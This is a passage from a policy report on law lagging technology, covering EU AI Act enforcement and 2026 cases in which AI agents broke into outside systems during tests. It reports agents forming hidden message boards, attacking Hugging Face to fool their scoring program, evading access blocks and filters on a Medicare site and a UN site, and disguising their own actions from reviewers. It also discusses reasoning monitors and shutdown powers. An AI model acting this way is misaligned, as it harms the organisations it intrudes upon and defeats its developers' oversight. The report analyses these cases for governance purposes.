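But the amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, which the original Act had not explicitly prohibited. Apps that "undress" people in photographs had since become common, and the recitals give this as a reason for changing the law. The ban covers systems intended to make such images and general image generators whose makers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes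 amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Enforcement so far

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

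The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers. Others give the date as 29 August. The requests required makers of some of the most advanced models to answer questions about safety, security and outside testing. They also required a separate group of more than 30 companies, which had not published a proper summary of their training data, to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can examine a model if the answers are not good enough.

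In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Commission had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, among others, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). AI agents from the two American companies had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about claims that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

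In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A case could become a dispute with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

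The companies would have a serious legal defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they are put on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU will have little power over a dangerous model during the period when outsiders know least about it, before its maker decides to sell it.

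Even after a model is on the market, its maker remains the main source of information about it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups complain that the Act's strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should help, but 36 people cannot independently repeat every developer's tests.

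### Too late, too early or adaptable

The Act arguably came too late. CFG notes that it took more than three years to pass while the technology kept accelerating. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for a year. About three weeks before that year ended, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Earlier enforcement powers might not have prevented the attack, given the research exemption, but they would have allowed the Commission to question OpenAI about its testing practices beforehand.

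A faster law would probably have been worse. If the EU had passed the proposal in 2022, the law would have had a weak chapter on general-purpose models or none at all, and lawmakers would have had to start again after ChatGPT. They could add the chapter because they were still working on the law. They learned what they needed to regulate only once millions of people were using it, which is the problem Collingridge described.

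Others think the Act came too early. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that it demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and gave the EU more time without fixing this. The missing standards support part of her case, since lawmakers imposed detailed duties before anyone had worked out how companies should meet them. CFG also worries that the Act is premature and could commit institutions to a path that does not match how AI develops. It lists several large issues outside the Act's scope, including defence, job losses and the concentration of power.

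The Act's list of uses was incomplete rather than wrong. People turned down for jobs or loans by a faulty program need protection whether or not other models can hack into companies. The chapter on models covers some of what the list missed, but AI agents may need further rules. In November 2026 the Act's advisory forum, which brings together business and civil society, was still considering whether to make agents one of its topics.

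Virkkunen, by contrast, says the Act can keep up because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and the Commission can draw on a panel of 60 scientific experts, according to Arab48. The amendment partly supports her view, because the EU changed a major law in about eight months and beat the deadline, which Congress has rarely managed in the cases above. At METR's long-run rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double a little over once in that time, instead of nearly ten times.

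But in those eight months lawmakers mostly gave themselves and companies more time. Job applicants must wait another 16 months for new protections that were due in August 2026. The ban on "undressing" apps is better evidence that the law can adapt, because it responded to a new harm created by the technology. It was also an unusually easy case, with obvious victims and few defenders. Nothing comparable has yet tested the chapter on general-purpose models, where the facts are harder to establish and the companies are much more powerful.

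## AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Most of the EU's rules on AI models apply once a company puts a model on the market. In 2026 several companies disclosed that AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little human direction, had entered other organisations' computers during internal work such as tests. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June, and OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Public bodies learned of both intrusions from companies.

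### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models, including one it never meant to release, could break into software. Developers run such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and intended each to work alone, without internet access. For the tests, it also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products.

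OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service, and the security staff who repaired it deleted the agents' messages as a side effect. The leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board or why it mattered, so they let the tests resume. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

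METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most were not involved. Many of the participants had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They began looking for ways to fool the program that scored them, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. They were trying to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the program did not contain, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but carried on, while others refused to take part.

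Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face caught the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

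As at Boeing, different people at OpenAI knew different parts of what was happening. The team that saw the messages in May could have warned the staff who restarted the tests in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI also had software that monitors what models write while they reason, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

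### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on Australian health spending used a public website with statistics on Medicare, the country's health insurance scheme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. The site held mostly aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

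OpenAI discovered this in August, during a review it had begun partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September it told Services Australia, the agency responsible, by emailing a public mailbox. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Services Australia informed the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and its own minister that week; the prime minister's office heard the following weekend, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public on 23 September.

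| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI understood | 20 July | August |
| Affected organisation knew of an intrusion | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 10 September, from OpenAI |
| Affected organisation knew who was responsible | By 21 July | 10 September |
| A public body knew of an intrusion | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10 September, from OpenAI |
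| The public knew OpenAI was responsible | 21 July | 23 September |

The observational lag in the Medicare case was 84 days, counting the last 12 days of June, all of July and August, and the first 10 days of September.

12 + 31 + 31 + 10 = 84 days

OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for the first part of that time. If it found out on 1 August, it was unaware for 44 days and then took 40 days to tell anyone in Australia. If it found out on 31 August, it was unaware for 74 days and then took 10. A strict reporting deadline would have removed at most about half of the delay. Shortening the rest would have required OpenAI to check its agents' activity much sooner, or Services Australia to notice an intruder on an old website.

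Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", but the message then took five days to get from a public mailbox to the agency that deals with cyberattacks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra as well.

Other developers had similar incidents. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's announcement and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic disclosed the first three on 30 July. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during security tests. It also describes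 an incident, reported by outside researchers, in which OpenAI's agents hit a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June, getting round a filter meant to block them.

### What governments could require at the time

Laws on data breaches usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. They rest on the assumption that an intruder is a criminal who will keep quiet, so the victim is the most likely source of a report. That worked for Hugging Face, which detected the attack before OpenAI did. It failed for Medicare, which could not report an intrusion it had not noticed, even though the developer had records of it.

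Criminal law was not much better suited to these incidents, because American computer crime law generally requires intentional access, and no person directed the agents' individual steps. Hugging Face's chief executive also said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The United States had no federal law that required developers to report such incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour. Whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies is debatable.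 The Medicare intrusion probably does not, and even if it did, the developer would have had to report it to California rather than to the Australian government.

The European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August, and it is unclear whether the rules cover internal tests. So in June and July no government had both timely information about the agents and clear power to stop them. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time. On the four-part test, Hugging Face could detect the attack and defend its own servers, but it could not stop the internal tests that were causing it.

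### Pauses, investigations and a voluntary accord

After the July attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, moved staff to security work and delayed its largest planned training run. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. In September, OpenAI announced a second, wider pause after an agent in another training run got past a network filter. These expensive decisions show that a developer can stop when it wants to, but OpenAI itself decided when to stop and what would count as safe enough to start again.

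After an OpenAI agent hacked a Medicare web portal, Australia set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents and began a forensic investigation. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", and a minister asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site. Moving the data will help protect the statistics, but a review does not require OpenAI to report future intrusions.

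In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list American inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states. They object to the phrase "rogue agents" because it draws attention away from the company's management. This is a useful correction, since people decided to run the tests with fewer safeguards, left the monitoring off and restarted the tests in July. But the agents' behaviour still matters, because even more careful managers would have needed to know why models given one task worked together on another.

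On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Both the accord and the government's own testing of models are voluntary, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) puts the budget of the federal testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for overseeing drugs. She campaigns for stricter rules, and the comparison is a little unfair because drug regulators oversee thousands of products. But $10 million is very little for checking companies that spend billions on a single generation of models.

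The states have gone further. A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after establishing that it happened. Illinois also has a law on advanced AI. An expert report commissioned by California's governor recommends that developers prove they can shut their models down, that state-licensed auditors continuously monitor the largest companies, and that the state be able to order a dangerous model shut down. The last recommendation would give a public body the power to stop a model, the part of the four-part test that most existing rules omit.

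Kornbluh describes bills in Congress that would require developers to report incidents, keep a working off switch, and let government-assigned testers examine models before release or wide internal use. The provision on internal use would partly close the gap left by the EU's research exemption, though an early test by a small team might still not be covered. The bills were still proposals at the end of November. Trump had said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

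Other governments have so far mostly issued statements. Twenty-two countries declared on 21 September that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The countries indicated that an independent supervisory body is needed, but their declaration does not create one.

### Less understanding inside the laboratories

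The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises a study in which 40 experts convened by the United Nations examined the July attack. The experts see the neglect of basic security practices as the immediate lesson, but they are more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

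Better security or better communication between teams would deal with the first problem. The second is closer to the most serious meaning of "no one fully understands", in which even people with full access cannot find an explanation. OpenAI believes its agents learned to exchange messages because it had trained models to cooperate on other tasks. That is plausible, but the company worked it out afterwards. The panel gives no probability that people will lose control of AI, which it defines as being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. It says only that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

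Even the investigation shows how hard it has become to check what agents do. METR's researchers studied about five days of activity, and they published their report on 26 August, four weeks after first visiting OpenAI on 29 July. The roughly 1,300 records were each extremely long, so the researchers gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the records, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their own actions.

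The companies also use AI for a growing share of their research. Anthropic reported in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic chose the definition of "led" and used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The increase over six months is more informative than the level, provided Anthropic applied the same definition throughout. Kornbluh reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work.

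A researcher who directs ten AI systems may get more done than one who runs every experiment personally, but will usually know less about each experiment. The same is true of any manager, but a manager can normally question the people who did the work and has some experience of when to trust them.

With AI, the nearest equivalent is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever its advanced models use software tools in training or tests. But it has reported that its newest model's written reasoning is harder to monitor. This too is the company's own assessment, though it had little to gain by admitting it. If the trend continues, OpenAI's main remedy for the July attack will become less reliable as its models become more capable.

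### Three questions for a developer

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to publish its answers to three questions.

1. Which people in the organisation can say no, and who is responsible if the work goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders check the decision, and what power do they have if they think it is wrong?
3. What will the organisation do if AI systems develop new ones too quickly for people to check them?

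They would accept an answer only if it names a person, gives a date and a number that outsiders can measure, and describes a stop that somebody has used or tested. "We take safety seriously" would meet none of these conditions. If a company has never stopped anything, they would rather it say so than describe its procedures.

OpenAI has made some progress on the question of who can say no. It says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it has used its power to stop. It has not published the names of the people responsible. If it had settled this before July, someone might have noticed that the staff restarting the tests lacked information that another team already had. But a named person can also become a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a record of who gave warnings and what the decision-maker knew, so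 that a later review can judge the decision without relying on its outcome.

In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, and that the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product or demand more capital. The embedded evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything, and in October the paper found no laboratory that had said who outside the company has that power.

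METR's investigation shows the limits of access without authority, because it depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, which excluded the earlier training incidents, and it could remove information that was not already public. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. It also admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of its wording. METR stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI gave it more records when it asked.

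The third question is the hardest to answer with a number. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each new generation of models took to build, next to how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. They accept that the comparison does not measure safety, because a longer review is not necessarily a better one. But it would show whether a company keeps starting the next model before anyone has finished checking the last.

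They present all this as a first step that one company could take alone. They cite fifty older control mechanisms in support, almost all of which began as a single rule adopted by one party. That is encouraging, but the list includes only mechanisms that lasted, so it cannot show how many first steps led nowhere. Bank supervision also became dependable only after legislators put it into law.

### The case for leaving it to the developers

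The main argument against binding rules is that the companies dealt with these incidents themselves. OpenAI identified its agents within a day of its own alert, told Hugging Face, published a long technical report and let outsiders examine the evidence. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion through its own search, and Anthropic found its incidents the same way. The known harm was small. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists as further mitigating factors that the agents were taking a hacking test with some of their usual restraints removed and that OpenAI may have set up the test environment badly. The essay still considers the incident important, because the agents did what they were told by means nobody wanted, which is exactly the problem researchers had warned about.

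On this view, a law would mostly be a burden. Legislators would need years to write it, and the EU's experience suggests that parts of it would be out of date or unworkable when it took effect. Engineers would spend time on paperwork instead of building better sandboxes. Some people in the industry therefore say that companies should get the engineering right and let independent evaluators ask questions. A law could even make matters worse, because companies that fear penalties might avoid searching their records so that they have nothing to report. Anthropic might have been less willing to search 141,000 records if it had been fined for each discovery.

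Containment worked less well than this suggests. Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI knew about it. Most of the agents had stopped attacking Hugging Face by the time of OpenAI's alert on 19 July, because many of their runs had ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended then. Agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network until 19 July. The harm was also small partly because the agents were trying to pass a test and find some statistics. With the same access, an agent pursuing something more valuable could have done much more damage.

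Whether regulation would cost too much depends on the rule. Requiring a licence for every large training run would be expensive, and nobody yet knows what standard a model should have to meet. Requiring developers to report an incident to the victim and a public body within a few days would cost little, because they already have the information. Australia would have benefited from such a rule in August. The reports would also let someone compare incidents across companies. This matters because, as the UN panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* points out, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

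Penalties could discourage companies from looking for incidents, a problem that aviation has partly solved. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential scheme can usually avoid a penalty for it, while accidents go to investigators who do not need the airline's permission. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst. METR is asking companies to do this voluntarily, whereas air crash investigations are mandatory.

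## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The answers to the six questions differ widely from case to case. Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer have separate rows because the danger from recombinant DNA turned out to be small, while the danger to the ozone layer was real.

| Case | What the rules assumed | What changed | Who knew what | Who could stop it | What followed | How the gap closed |
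|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Wars start slowly enough for Congress to debate | One order can destroy cities within minutes | Presidents and a few officials knew; voters learned decades later | The president | No nuclear war since 1945, but no public say in a launch | Still open |
| Derivatives | Standard contracts trade on exchanges | A huge market in private contracts | Each firm knew its own contracts | The CFTC until 2000, then almost nobody | A panic in which officials could not tell who owed what | A law of 2010, after the crisis |
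| 737 MAX | A modified aircraft is a familiar one | One faulty sensor could push the nose down | Parts of Boeing; very few people at the FAA | The FAA, foreign regulators, airlines, Boeing | 346 deaths | Grounding in 2019, law in 2020 |
| Social media | Websites host posts and remove bad ones | Software chooses what each person sees | Companies had the data; outsiders saw the harm | Mainly the companies | Harm to some users, disputed effects on politics | Partly in the EU, hardly in the US |
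| Recombinant DNA | Ordinary laboratory care is enough | Bacteria could carry foreign genes | The scientists, who published a warning | Scientists, the NIH, Cambridge's council | No known harm, short delays to research | Guidelines of 1976 |
| Ozone layer | Chemicals do harm near their users | CFCs reached the stratosphere | Nobody until 1974, then anyone who read the science | Governments and a few manufacturers | Damage that is slowly healing | A treaty of 1987, tightened since |
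| EU AI Act | Every AI product has a purpose | Models that can do many kinds of task | Developers; some officials by 2021 | Developers; the Commission since August 2026 | Too early to say | Partly |
| AI agents | Victims notice and report intrusions | Agents entered outside systems during internal work | Developers, sometimes weeks before the victim | Developers | Little known damage | Still open |

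In most of these cases, someone knew enough to warn others before the worst happened. Born questioned the derivatives market ten years before the panic, a Boeing test pilot had a "catastrophic" result in a simulator in 2012, and activists warned Facebook about Myanmar for years. The clearest exception is the ozone layer before 1974, when no chemist, company or government knew that CFCs could destroy ozone. That case had one of the best outcomes even though people knew the least at the start, partly because the ozone layer can recover.

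Each lag below is the number of years until the first binding or funded step was adopted. "Open" means no such step had been adopted by December 2026.

| Case | Change | A public body saw it | First step | Observational lag | Institutional lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | 1945 | 1945 | None | 0 | 81, open |
| Derivatives | 1993 | 1998 | 2010 | 5 | 12 |
| 737 MAX | March 2016 | October 2018 | November 2018 | 2.6 | 0.02 |
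| Social media | 2006 | 2018 | 2022 (EU); none by Congress on feeds | 12 | 4 (EU); 8, open (US) |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1974 | 1976 | Under 1 | 2 |
| Ozone layer | 1930s | 1974 | 1978 (US); 1987 (treaty) | About 40 | 4 (US); 13 (treaty) |
| EU AI Act | June 2020 | November 2021 | August 2024 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| AI agents (Medicare) | June 2026 | September 2026 | None | 0.2 | Open |

Speed alone did not produce good results. The FAA issued a directive nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, but it did not prevent the second. The ozone layer case, usually remembered as a success, has by far the longest observational lag. Its rules look early only if counted from the 1974 warning rather than from the first sales of CFCs in the 1930s.

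The EU's institutional lag also depends on the end date chosen, and would be two years longer if counted until the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

### Three causes of a gap

A government can leave a gap by being slow, by choosing not to govern, or by governing the wrong thing. American derivatives rules had all three problems. The 1993 exemption soon stopped fitting the market, Congress chose in 2000 not to govern most of it, and the SEC's reporting duty did not apply until eleven years after the 2010 reform.

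Faster procedures don't help when outdated governance is a deliberate choice. Congress took just five months to block the CFTC after Born asked her questions, and faster procedures would only have let it act sooner. Sole presidential authority over a nuclear first strike is also a deliberate choice, since Congress has examined it and left it unchanged. These cases need a political remedy, such as a sunset clause. A five-year clause in the act of 2000 would have forced legislators to vote again in 2005, while AIG was building up its risks. They might still have renewed the exemption, but they would have had to defend it.

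In the cases of the 737 MAX and the AI Act, the main problem was that the rules covered the wrong thing. The aircraft rules covered separate changes instead of the whole aircraft, and the AI Act covered intended uses instead of models. Data breach laws that rely on the victim to report have the same fault. Passing such rules sooner would not correct it. Someone needs access to the technology and a duty to keep checking what the rules no longer cover.

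American law on social media started in this group and has since moved towards deliberate choice. Congress has known about ranked feeds for years, but its members cannot agree on what to do about them.

Slowness is the main problem where a government has already decided what it wants, as with the EU's technical standards for high-risk AI and researchers' access to platform data. More staff, firm deadlines and the power to update details without passing a new law can help. Slowness may also be the main problem with AI agents, but the incidents are only a few months old.

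*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) similarly sorts the legal uncertainties that technology creates into three kinds: whether a rule applies, whether it still achieves its aim, and which institution has the authority to decide. The dispute over the AI Act is about whether the rule applies to internal tests, and the 1998 quarrel between the CFTC and the SEC was partly about which institution had authority. A deliberate choice is different because it may leave no uncertainty. After 2000, for example, it was clear that the CFTC could not supervise most swaps.

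### Aviation, computer crime and automated trading

Three technologies from outside the cases give some idea of how long governments usually take, and of how easily the figure changes.

Congress first regulated civil aviation in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Britain had acted in 1920 and the Soviet Union in 1921. There was hardly anything to regulate in 1903. Counted from the end of the First World War, when pilots began to tour the country in cheap surplus aircraft, the American delay was about eight years. Industry leaders asked for the law because frequent accidents were frightening customers away.

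With computer crime, the lag depends on what counts as a computer. Enthusiasts were tricking the telephone network into giving them free calls by the mid-1960s, about 20 years before Congress passed its first computer crime law in 1984. Counted from the late 1970s, when people began to buy home computers, the lag is closer to seven years.

After roughly 20 years with too little law on computer crime, Americans had 25 years with too much. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) traces how Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 with break-ins to government and financial networks in mind, then extended it in 1996 to practically any computer connected to the internet. The act punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access". On a broad reading, an employee who checked private email at work against company policy was a criminal. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021,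 six to three, in the case of a police officer who had searched a database of number plates for private reasons.

Automated trading best shows the effect of the start date. High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. This became possible around 1998 and grew quickly after 2005. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The exchanges' circuit breakers, introduced in 1988, stopped all trading if the Dow Jones index fell by 10%. The index fell by at most 9.16%, so trading continued while some individual shares lost nearly all their value.

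On 10 June the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. This was 35 days after the crash, five years after the rise of high-frequency trading and twelve years after its beginnings. People can therefore make the law look slow or quick by choosing to measure from the invention or from the disaster. The fairest starting point is probably when enough people were using the technology for it to cause the harm in question.

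Regulators took much longer to set up a way to trace what had happened than a way to pause trades. They had no single record of who had placed which orders, and in 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to build one, called the consolidated audit trail. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020, and the system for customer details was not finished until 2024. In 2025, fifteen years after the flash crash, the parties were still arguing over what the record should contain and who should pay for it. That year the SEC let firms leave out customers' names and addresses because of privacy concerns, and a federal appeals court threw out the plan for funding the system.

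### Does law really lag?

Some scholars object to the idea of a race between law and technology. The University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* describes the usual picture, in which scientists and engineers make new things possible and law then sets rules for how people behave. Sheila Jasanoff argues in *Law, Science, and Technology* that law is involved from the start and shapes what people accept as proof, who owns an invention, which risks are acceptable and the conditions in which researchers make discoveries. In *What if law shaped technologies?*, a podcast from the European Parliament's research service, Kritikos (2018) likewise argues that technology never operates outside its legal context.

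The cases give this view a lot of support. Certification and training rules gave Boeing reasons to modify an old aircraft and keep it feeling familiar, so they helped produce MCAS. Social media companies grew under the protection of Section 230, and DuPont put more or less effort into finding CFC substitutes depending on how likely regulation seemed.

If law helps to make a technology, then the claim that law lags behind technology can be an excuse. A legislature that has decided to leave an industry alone can present its decision as an unfortunate delay. In *Governing innovation*, Jasanoff recalls asking her students at Harvard Law School in 2009 whether they would ever say no to an innovation. The class fell silent, in the middle of a recession that she blames partly on "ingenious but unregulated innovation" in finance. By her own argument, "unregulated" understates Congress's role, since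 swaps were largely unregulated in 2008 because of a law Congress had passed.

Still, some of the delay is real. Nobody chose to let the SEC's reporting rules take eleven years, and no statute encouraged OpenAI's agents to break into an Australian website. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) seems to get the balance right. It accepts that law may well come too early or too late, but warns that people who consider only its timing will overlook what law is already doing.

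### The case for general law

Dickinson, by contrast, thinks legislators do too much about new technology, and that the general law of negligence, contract, fraud and property is usually enough. When ChatGPT falsely claimed that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, ordinary defamation law already applied. A company that is at fault for publishing a damaging falsehood is liable, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

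Dickinson argues that special laws turn the guesses of their time into rules. Some early American lift laws barred anyone under eighteen from operating a lift that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, and New York banned women from the job before seven in the morning. He also expects big companies to influence such laws and to survive them better than small ones. He reports that after Mississippi required social media sites to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. He concedes that new technology "very often" requires legal innovation, but thinks it is usually enough to clarify how existing law applies.

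Two of the cases support him more than one might expect. Section 230 gave websites a special rule in place of the general law of libel, and the derivatives act of 2000 overrode state laws that might have restrained AIG. But both statutes gave an industry an exemption, so his warning should apply to special favours as much as to special restrictions. An industry's influence also doesn't always lead to more rules, since the financial firms lobbied for fewer in 1998.

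Liability works badly when the harm is spread thinly or cannot be undone. Courts need a victim who can identify a defendant, and nobody with skin cancer could have proved which manufacturer's spray cans had caused it. Boeing was subject to ordinary liability while it developed the MAX. Liability can compensate families and perhaps make the next manufacturer more careful, but it did not prevent the two crashes, which killed everyone on board.

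Dickinson also admits that fault is hard to assign when an accident is caused by a neural network that nobody can interpret. He thinks courts have several ways to adapt. Perhaps they do, but courts would have to develop these case by case, after accidents have happened.

He wants innovation to be legal by default until it demonstrably causes harm. A post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most regulation of technology, argues on economic grounds that regulation is hard to reverse and its benefits are uncertain, so a government that waits keeps its options open, much like a company that delays building a factory. This reasoning is sound when the rule is harder to undo than the harm, but in both early-rule cases the harm was harder to undo. The NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years, and chlorine from CFCs stays in the atmosphere for decades.

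The default also determines who has to campaign for a change, as Crootof and Ard point out. The people a technology harms must organise if it is legal until someone restricts it, while those who profit from it must organise if it needs permission. Those who profit are often fewer, richer and better organised. Several of the rules fit this pattern. Scientists soon got the NIH guidelines relaxed, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties in eight months, but it took a financial crisis to reverse the act of 2000. The computer crime law may have stayed broad for so long because the people at risk from it were scattered office workers with no lobby. This suggests that a rule that is too strict for a powerful industry is easier to correct than one that is too lax, which is a reason to doubt Dickinson's default.

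### The technologies nobody remembers

All these comparisons rest on a small and biased sample. Governments hold inquiries and journalists write books when a technology goes badly wrong, so these cases are much better documented than those where little happened.

The bias can create a false pattern. Suppose legislators react late to 80 new technologies out of 100 and early to the other 20, and one in ten goes badly wrong in each group. Eight disasters will follow late rules and two will follow early ones. A historian who studies only the disasters will find that 80% of them followed late rules, even though the timing made no difference.

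The cases leave out technologies that were regulated late or not at all but did little harm. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of molecules, may be one. Marchant recalls in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that some people insisted around 2006 that only binding law could govern it. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology, and no famous disaster had followed. A fair test of the claim would require choosing technologies without knowing how they turned out, then examining both the rules and the results. None of the evidence above comes from such a study.

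The recombinant DNA and ozone layer cases solve part of the problem, because they show that governments can act before harm is proven and that long delays are not inevitable. But they don't show how often early rules work, because they are also famous cases, known for having gone well. Early rules that failed or stifled something useful are probably as easy to forget as late rules that did no damage.

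The two cases also differ in what they show about a world without the rules. For recombinant DNA, weaker precautions would probably have been enough. For ozone, chemists can calculate what more CFCs would have done, so it is the strongest evidence in the set that rules prevented a disaster. The evidence is next strongest for the 737 MAX, because investigators could trace the fault from one sensor to the crash and identify the facts that would have alerted an engineer. It is weakest for social media, because nobody can rerun American politics without ranked feeds.

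### What closed the gaps

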